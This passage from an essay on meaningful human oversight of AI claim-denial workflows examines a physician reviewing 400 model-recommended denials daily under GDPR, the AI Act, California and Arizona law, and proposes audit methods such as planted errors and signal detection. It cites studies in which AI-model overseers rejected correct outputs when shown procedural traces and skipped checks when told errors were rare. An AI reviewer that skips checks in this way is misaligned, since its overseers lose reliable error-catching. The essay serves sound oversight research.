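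The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force that July and postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and the later one to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The listed uses include pricing and risk assessment in health insurance, and public authorities' decisions about eligibility for healthcare. They don't clearly include a private insurer's decisions on claims.

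### California's definition of human involvement

California has the most detailed definition of human involvement. Its rules on automated decisionmaking technology apply when a business uses the technology to make a significant decision about someone without human involvement. To count as involved, a human reviewer must know how to interpret and use the technology's output, "review and analyze" it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision, according to Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits* (2025). Businesses that use the technology for significant decisions must comply from 1 January 2027.

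The definition doesn't mention time. During the consultation, some commenters asked for an explicit requirement that reviewers have enough time and resources, because of the risk of automation bias. The California Privacy Protection Agency replied in *FSOR Appendix B* that analysing the output already includes "devoting the necessary time and resources". It added that a business can't exempt itself from the rules through self-certification. But after businesses complained that analysing "all" information might be impossible, the agency said that reviewers needn't do so. These replies show how the agency understands its rule, though a court might give them less weight than the rule itself.

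An earlier version, the California Privacy Protection Agency's *CPPA Draft Risk Assessment and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations*, also covered technology whose output was "a key factor" in a person's decision. That definition would probably have included the physician's 400 denials, however carefully she reviewed them. The regulator later narrowed it to focus on the riskier case of decisions without human involvement and to make the rules simpler for businesses to implement. The advocacy group EPIC (2025) objected to the change because people tend to rely too much on automated systems even when they make the final decision themselves.

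EPIC's objection fits the experimental evidence on how advice affects people. Under the final rule, a business with a qualifying reviewer doesn't have to offer people the notice, opt-out and explanation required for an automated decision, even if the model's recommendation strongly influenced the reviewer. But the earlier version of the rule would have covered a great many decisions, including good ones in which a person used a score sensibly, as the child-protection teams in Colorado did.

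The rule may not apply to the insurer anyway. The California Privacy Protection Agency removed "insurance" from its list of significant decisions but kept healthcare services, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*. Faegre Drinker adds that insurers have to follow the state's privacy law only for personal information that isn't subject to the Insurance Code. Another California law, SB 1120, protects patients more directly. Since January 2025, it has allowed only a physician or another competent, licensed health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary, after considering the patient's history and circumstances.

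### Arizona's "independent medical judgment"

Under the Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), an insurer may not deny a claim as medically unnecessary until its medical director has "individually" reviewed the denial. The director must "exercise independent medical judgment" and "may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source". The same requirements apply when an insurer denies prior authorization, which is approval of a treatment in advance. The law took effect on 1 July 2026.

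An earlier version of the bill would have banned the use of AI to deny claims on medical grounds, according to a summary by the Arizona House of Representatives. The final version doesn't mention AI. The insurer can still use a model to recommend denials, but the physician can't rely solely on that recommendation, or on one from a nurse or contractor. The Arizona Medical Association proposed the bill, and its *Keeping Healthcare Human* (2026) describes the law as prohibiting insurers from using AI as the final decision-maker. That is a fair reading, but the law sets no minimum time for a review and no limit on how many reviews a physician can do in a day.

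Arizona now requires a physician's judgment for prior authorization denials. It had stopped requiring a physical signature on them in September 2025, although insurers must record which medical director was responsible, according to ResourcePro's *Arizona Clarifies 2025 Health Insurance Denial Rules*.

### Four hundred denials a day

The table applies each rule to the physician, assuming that most of the files need a real medical assessment and that she usually reads only the model's summary.

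| Rule | Does it cover her denials? | Is her review enough? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, if losing the payment affects the patient significantly | Probably not, because she doesn't consider the relevant data |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Unclear for a private insurer, and not before December 2027 | Unclear, because the article is mainly about what the system lets her do |
| UK Act | Yes, on the same condition as the GDPR | Probably not, for the same reason as under the GDPR |
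| California's privacy rules | Probably not | Probably not, because 72 seconds is too short to analyse most files |
| Arizona's HB 2175 | Yes, if the denial is on grounds of medical necessity | Probably not, because she relies on the model's recommendation alone |

Different files could change these answers. Suppose 360 of the 400 claims lack a required document and take her 20 seconds each. That uses two hours and leaves nine minutes for each of the other 40. She still averages 72 seconds, but she might now pass every test. A regulator therefore needs to know how she divided her time between easy and difficult claims, not just the daily total.

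The consequences of an inadequate review also differ. In Arizona, the insurer may not issue a denial on medical grounds without the physician's independent review. Under the GDPR, the UK Act and California's rules, an inadequate review makes the decision count as automated, but it can still be lawful if the insurer meets other conditions. Depending on the rule, the insurer might have to get the patient's explicit consent, explain how the system works, or let the patient contest the decision before a person.

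An insurer can therefore avoid those duties with a superficial review that counts as human involvement. Some patients would be better off if the insurer admitted that the model was deciding and gave them a proper appeal to someone who read the whole file. But a patient who is too ill to appeal would lose the small chance that the reviewing physician would notice a problem.

These rules also mostly concern procedure. The physician could spend ten minutes on the hip claim, decide independently that a husband in hospital still counts as an able adult, and deny the claim. She would probably have met the requirements for human involvement, even though she failed to see what the criterion was for.

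### The moral crumple zone

If the denial harms the patient, the insurer can point out that a licensed physician approved it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called a position like the physician's a "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, even if the operator had little control over what happened. This protects the reputation of the system and the company behind it.

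One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open and was letting out cooling water, but a light in the control room suggested it was shut. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve. Early accounts blamed the operators for misunderstanding the situation, although the design of the control room had misled them.

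A later accident in Arizona is less clear-cut. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe while the safety driver was looking at her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board found that her failure to watch the road was the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about their tendency to stop paying attention when the car drove itself. Prosecutors decided that Uber wasn't criminally liable, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She could have watched the road, so she wasn't merely a scapegoat, but Uber had given her a monotonous job in which inattention was predictable.

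The physician's position is similar. She could refuse to sign denials she hasn't read, but she didn't choose the caseload. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can give people responsibility "but not the agency" to prevent harm. The rules on human involvement could make this worse by encouraging insurers to put someone's name on every decision.

### Does someone have to be named?

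Defenders of named reviewers can reply that without them, nobody is accountable for the decision. The patient gets a letter from a company, and each person she calls can say that someone else was responsible. A physician who could lose her licence has a reason to resist a caseload of 400 denials a day, while a company might treat an occasional fine as a business expense.

The reply is right that individual responsibility can change how people behave, but wrong that nobody could answer for a decision without it. A company or government can answer as a body, as List and Pettit argue and as the Australian government's repayments after Robodebt illustrate. Even if one person must be named, that doesn't explain why it should be the physician rather than the manager who decided she should handle 400 denials a day.

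The law can hold senior people responsible, as British financial regulation does. Under the Senior Managers Regime, banks and insurers must make named executives responsible for important parts of the business. If the firm breaks the rules in an executive's area, the regulator can act against that executive for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it. A similar rule could make one executive responsible for how much time and information the insurer's physicians have.

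The physician should still answer for what she controls. If the insurer gave her ten minutes for each file and she spent them reading the news, blaming her wouldn't make her a moral crumple zone. Elish's argument is strongest against blaming someone for being the last person to handle a decision, without asking what she could have done.

### Duties on the reviewer and on the organisation

Arizona's law governs how the medical director reviews a denial, but it also limits the insurer. If she has 400 denials to review and insists on ten minutes for each, she can review 48 in an eight-hour day, and the insurer can't lawfully issue the other 352 until a medical director reviews them. It would have to hire more physicians, deny fewer claims or make patients wait. This gives her some power over her caseload if she is willing to use it. If she signs all 400 anyway, the insurer saves money and she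 is the one who hasn't exercised the judgment the law requires. HB 2175 itself doesn't specify a penalty for either of them.

The AI Act puts more of the burden on organisations. An organisation that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This makes more sense in principle, because the organisation controls most of what a reviewer needs. But an insurer could try to comply by giving the physician a training certificate and an override button without reducing her caseload. Whether "support" includes enough time to read the files is debatable. California's regulator has been clearer on this, at least in its reply to commenters.

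The law should therefore make the organisation responsible for the caseload and the reviewer responsible for how she uses her time. No single caseload limit would suit every kind of file, so legislators could require the insurer to show that its physicians have enough time for the claims they receive. The insurer should also carry the burden of proof in a dispute, because its software can record how long the physician had each file open and whether she reached page nine, while the patient normally sees only the letter.

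## How can one find out where judgment lies in a given workflow?

An insurer that had to prove its physicians exercise judgment would probably start with its existing records of signatures, training certificates and how often staff override recommendations. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts checklists of such items with experiments. A checklist might ask whether someone has warned the overseer about trusting the AI too much. This is easy to check, but an insurer could tick every box even if its staff catch no errors. An experiment gives the staff some wrong outputs and measures whether they detect and correct them. It costs more and needs people who know how to run such studies.

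### Why the override rate proves little

The override rate measures how often people reject a model's recommendations, but not whether they were right to do so. An external audit found that police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a Spanish algorithm that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95 per cent of cases, according to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025). If VioGén is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, the officers may have overridden exactly those cases, or the same number at random. The rate can also be low for reasons other than the reviewers' own judgment. Until 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories. Advisers were formally allowed to override it, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited this.

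Suppose two reviewers each check 1,000 outputs, of which 60 are wrong.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs overturned | 36 of 60 | 6 of 60 |
| Right outputs overturned | 47 of 940 | 94 of 940 |
| Override rate | 8.3% | 10% |
| Hit rate, $H$ | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| False-alarm rate, $F$ | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Reviewer B overrides more often, but she is as likely to overturn a correct output as an incorrect one, so she would do equally well by overturning every tenth output without reading it.

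Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates how well someone can tell wrong outputs from right ones and how readily she acts on her suspicions. It assumes that each output makes the reviewer suspicious to some degree, and that she overrides it if her suspicion passes a threshold. Her suspicion of right outputs follows a bell curve, and her suspicion of wrong ones follows another of the same width, further up the scale if she can tell them apart. Her sensitivity, $d'$, is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations:

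$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

where $z(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share $p$ of the curve below it. For the two reviewers,

$$d'_A = 0.253 - (-1.645) \approx 1.90, \qquad d'_B = -1.282 - (-1.282) = 0.$$

A high $d'$ doesn't guarantee that the overrides help. Reviewer A corrects 36 errors but introduces 47, so the number of wrong decisions rises from 60 to 71, and she fails the condition of human correction because her threshold for overriding is too low. If she kept the same $d'$ but raised her threshold until she overturned only 1 per cent of right outputs, she would correct about 20 errors and introduce about nine, leaving about 49 wrong decisions. Her present threshold may still be better if the errors she corrects are wrongful denials and those she introduces are wrongful payments, which are less serious. No threshold would make Reviewer B's overrides useful, so Reviewer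 B would do best never to override.

Accuracy alone can mislead a manager in a similar way. In *Beyond Accuracy: How Procedural Traces Shift the Decision Criterion of LLM Overseers*, Zihan Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models approve or reject another AI's restaurant recommendations. Some recommendations came with an account of how the AI had supposedly checked its work. When the customer reviews offered as evidence didn't name the restaurant, adding a detailed account lowered the models' accuracy from 80 to 70 per cent. Their $d'$ didn't fall, and they still caught almost every error, but they rejected 60 per cent of the correct recommendations, up from 39. A manager who looked only at accuracy might buy a more capable reviewer when the present one needed a different threshold. The reviewers in this study were all AI models, and they always had the evidence of each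 error in front of them.

### Planting errors

To calculate $d'$, the insurer must know which outputs were wrong. If its model is wrong on 0.5 per cent of claims, it would need 12,000 claims with known answers to get 60 errors. Planting errors is much quicker. Airports do it with Threat Image Projection, software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of real bags. *Human review*, part of the audit guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, suggests "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information. With 60 planted errors and enough ordinary outputs, the insurer could estimate Reviewer A's $d'$ to within about 0.35 either way.

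The auditor should measure what a reviewer notices separately from what she does about it. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in an AI's assessments of teaching videos. Experts flagged 44 per cent of the planted errors and 10 per cent of the correct outputs, a $d'$ of about 1.1. But they revised their own ratings about as often after seeing a planted error (21 per cent) as after a correct output (17 per cent), so their doubts about the AI had little visible effect on when they revised.

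It also matters why someone rejects an output. Zihan Chen and colleagues counted a rejection as a "right-reason hit" if the reviewer named the criterion that the recommendation violated. At the insurer, a nurse who rejects the hip claim's denial because of a smudged date, without having found page nine, would not score a right-reason hit.

Even a high score may not show judgment, because spotting a planted billing error only takes a comparison with a list.

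### Removing and replacing components

The auditor can also remove a component and see which decisions change. Removing the person and the AI in turn can test for synergy. Valerie Chen and colleagues define synergy in much the same terms but don't try the test on a working organisation. The insurer could run it on copies of closed claims without putting any patient at risk.

The auditor should compare the decisions one by one, because if the nurse improves 25 decisions and worsens 25, removing her leaves the average unchanged. A component can also change many decisions without judging anything. Cutting the telephone line to the ward might change the hip claim, and removing Reviewer B would change a tenth of all decisions. Conversely, if the nurse and the physician both read page nine, removing only one of them changes nothing. The auditor therefore has to remove components together as well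 as one at a time, and five components allow 32 combinations.

Replacing the nurse with another qualified nurse is less drastic. If the decisions stay the same, both nurses may have recognised the right answers, or both may have accepted whatever the model recommended. Trying a clerk with no clinical training can help show which. If the clerk's decisions also match, the nurses' training probably isn't affecting the result. If the two nurses decide differently, the outcome depends on who is on duty, perhaps because one has better judgment or just a different temperament.

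Replacing one person with a colleague won't reveal a bias they share. The EDPS describes field experiments in which 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending worked with or without AI recommendations. They were no more likely to follow a fairer system's recommendations than an unfair one's, and they tended to put the company's interests before fairness. Replacing one of them with another might have made little difference.

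### A case nobody planned for

The most direct way to test for the four marks of judgment is with a claim that the rules didn't foresee. In uncommon cases, a person rightly sees that an algorithm is wrong. Campagner and colleagues call these "broken leg" cases, a term from the psychologist Paul Meehl.

The auditor could write three versions of a patient's file. In each, the patient is relying on her daughter, who is healthy in the original. The second version adds a note that the daughter has just broken her wrist, and the third adds a note that she broke it ten years ago. A workflow that responds to what matters should treat only the second version differently from the original.

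The old fracture tests for a workflow that gets the right answer from the wrong feature. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) describes an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was really detecting snow, which appeared behind most of the wolves. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a reviewer might pay any claim whose file mentions an injured relative.

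One such file proves little, because the reviewer may have been lucky. The auditor needs dozens, and has to keep inventing new ones because the policy team can write a rule for a case like the broken wrist once it has seen one.

### Asking for reasons

Suppose the physician says she denied a claim because the husband can look after the patient. The auditor later gives her a file that is the same except that the husband is in hospital. If she denies that claim too and gives a different reason, her original reason probably didn't explain the decision. But she might have had two reasons that were each sufficient, so the auditor should ask for all her reasons before giving her the altered file.

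Reasons a reviewer records when she makes a decision are better evidence than those she gives afterwards. The ICO recommends logging what reviewers considered as well as what they decided. But an experienced nurse may respond to the right facts without being able to explain how, so a poor explanation shouldn't count heavily against her if her decisions change when they should.

Langer, Lazar and Baum warn that, without concrete standards, a company can rationalise almost any arrangement in hindsight as the best possible one. The insurer should therefore write down what would count as failure before it sees the results.

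### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed two conditions for keeping an automated system under "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons. The conditions apply to everyone involved with the system, including its designers.

**Tracking** means that the system responds to people's relevant moral reasons and to the relevant facts. The three versions of the daughter's file test whether the insurer's workflow responds to facts. To test whether it responds to reasons, the auditor can change the reasons. For example, if the policy team decides that patients should be able to have a visiting nurse, the auditor can check whether patients start getting one. The reasons needn't belong to the person who handles the case, so a workflow can track the policy team's reasons even if the physician never reads a file.

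**Tracing** requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be able to understand that others may legitimately hold her responsible for those effects. At the insurer, a programmer might know that the model ignores everything after page five but think that the physicians are responsible. A physician might accept that responsibility but believe the model reads the whole file. The workflow then fails the tracing requirement because neither person meets both conditions.

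An auditor could ask each person involved to predict what the workflow will do with ten unusual files and to say who would be accountable for the results. Someone who predicts badly doesn't understand the workflow, even if she describes it confidently.

Both conditions are hard to measure because someone has to decide whose reasons count, which reasons are relevant and how often the system must respond to them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can disagree about all of this. If a workflow changes its decision on 40 of the 50 files where it should, the theory doesn't determine whether that is enough. This is a real limitation, but it matters less when the insurer compares two designs, since 40 is better than 20 wherever the threshold is set.

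Passing also doesn't make a workflow good. If the insurer's managers want to deny expensive claims regardless of what the patient needs, and the workflow reliably does this with their full understanding, it can meet both conditions.

### An audit of the claims workflow

Suppose that after the hip claim, the insurer adds a criterion under which an ill relative doesn't count as able to help. An auditor prepares two kinds of test file. Some involve an ill relative, which the new criterion covers. The others involve a problem that no rule mentions, such as a flooded flat or a broken lift. Clinicians from outside the insurer agree on the right answers beforehand. Each row of the table uses 50 fresh files, because nobody can read the same file twice as if it were new.

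The columns show invented results for four insurers, labelled by where the judgment turns out to lie. Each number is how many of the 50 files the workflow decides correctly.

| Test | In the physician | In the policy team's design | In the exchange | Nowhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative is ill | 43 | 45 | 44 | 4 |
| Relative is ill, old criteria restored | 41 | 4 | 42 | 3 |
| Something no rule mentions | 38 | 4 | 39 | 3 |
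| The same, with another physician | 15 | 5 | 37 | 4 |
| The same, without any physician | 4 | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| The same, without the nurse | 37 | 4 | 11 | 3 |
| The same, but nurse and physician can't talk | 38 | 3 | 12 | 4 |

A difference of two or three files could easily be chance, but a fall from 38 to 4 could not.

At the insurer in the "physician" column, removing the physician ruins the results, but removing the nurse doesn't. A replacement physician does much worse, so the insurer is relying on this particular person. If the replacement had scored 37, any competent physician could have supplied the judgment. If the judgment lay in the model, the score would stay near 38 even when every person accepted every recommendation.

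In the "design" column, who reviews the files makes no difference. The workflow handles cases involving ill relatives because the policy team thought about them, and restoring the old criteria removes that ability. It fails on cases involving flooded flats because nobody thought about those. The policy team should be able to explain the new criterion, while the reviewers may only be able to repeat it.

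The scores alone are not enough to justify an entry in the "exchange" column. The results get much worse without the nurse, the physician or the conversation between them, but that could happen even if the nurse only passes on a fact that the physician then judges. The auditor should record what each of them thinks before they talk. If the physician reaches the right answer as soon as she hears about the flood, the judgment is hers, and the nurse supplied information. If neither starts with the answer and each changes the other's view, it is more accurate to locate the judgment in the exchange.

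Low scores throughout suggest that nobody is judging, even though the new criterion exists. Perhaps no person or AI in the workflow reads the page that mentions the illness. But the scores would also be low if the physician considered every flood and broken lift and reached conclusions that the outside clinicians rejected. Her reasons can show which has happened. If she mentions the flood and explains why it doesn't matter, she has judged the claim, though perhaps badly.

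Where judgment lies may also differ between kinds of claim in one workflow. In a recruitment example, the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a hiring manager who weighs up a successful candidate's score, profile and responses, but rejects another candidate with a click because of a low score. An auditor who looked only at the people hired would find plenty of judgment and miss how little went into the rejection. The insurer's auditor should therefore test recommendations to pay as well as to deny, and report the results separately.

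### When nobody agrees on the right answer

Like many experiments, the audit leaves out cases on which experts disagree. Suppose ten clinicians split six to four over whether a flooded flat justifies fourteen days in a facility. Neither decision is clearly an error, so the auditor can't calculate a hit rate. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply signal detection to unfair outputs and point out that someone must first choose a standard of fairness.

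The auditor can still use the disputed files to examine how the reviewer reached her conclusion. He can check whether she noticed the flood, whether she would change her mind if the repairs finished early, and whether she treats similar patients alike. The answers are evidence of whether she exercised judgment, but they don't establish whether she judged well.

The EDPS recommends giving reviewers criteria for a good decision when a task has no clear right answer. This would make the reviewers easier to test, but it would also move some of the judgment to whoever writes the criteria.

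### Tests that people expect, and results that expire

Reviewers may behave differently if they know about the test. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) shows how much expectations can matter, though its reviewers were AI models. They were told to count each lookup as three minutes lost and each missed error as ten hours lost, so checking everything was worthwhile only if more than 4.5 per cent of drafts contained an error. Three in four reviewers checked nothing when told that the rate was 2 per cent. Reviewers checked more when told that it was higher. People with targets to meet have a similar incentive to skip checks when they expect few errors. If the auditor announces that one file in ten is a test, the results will show how staff search when they expect to find errors.

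Extra time can have the same effect. The AI reviewers found 32 per cent of the planted defects with one lookup and all of them with nine. The auditor should therefore mix the test files into the normal caseload, with the usual deadlines. In fairness, the auditor could tell staff that tests take place, but not how often or in which files. Staff who spend longer on test files than on ordinary ones have probably learned to recognise the tests.

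Even a good test result can go out of date. A new model may make different mistakes from the ones the auditor planted, and even if the model stays the same, people check less as they come to trust it. Langer, Lazar and Baum note that it is unclear how often organisations should repeat such tests, for example after a system update or a change of staff.

The insurer could run 50 new files after any change to the model, the criteria, the caseload or the staff. With so few files, it would notice a fall from 38 correct decisions to 20 but could easily miss a fall to 34. It would also have to keep following up on patients whose claims it denied, because Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe, and test files can't show what happens to patients after a denial.
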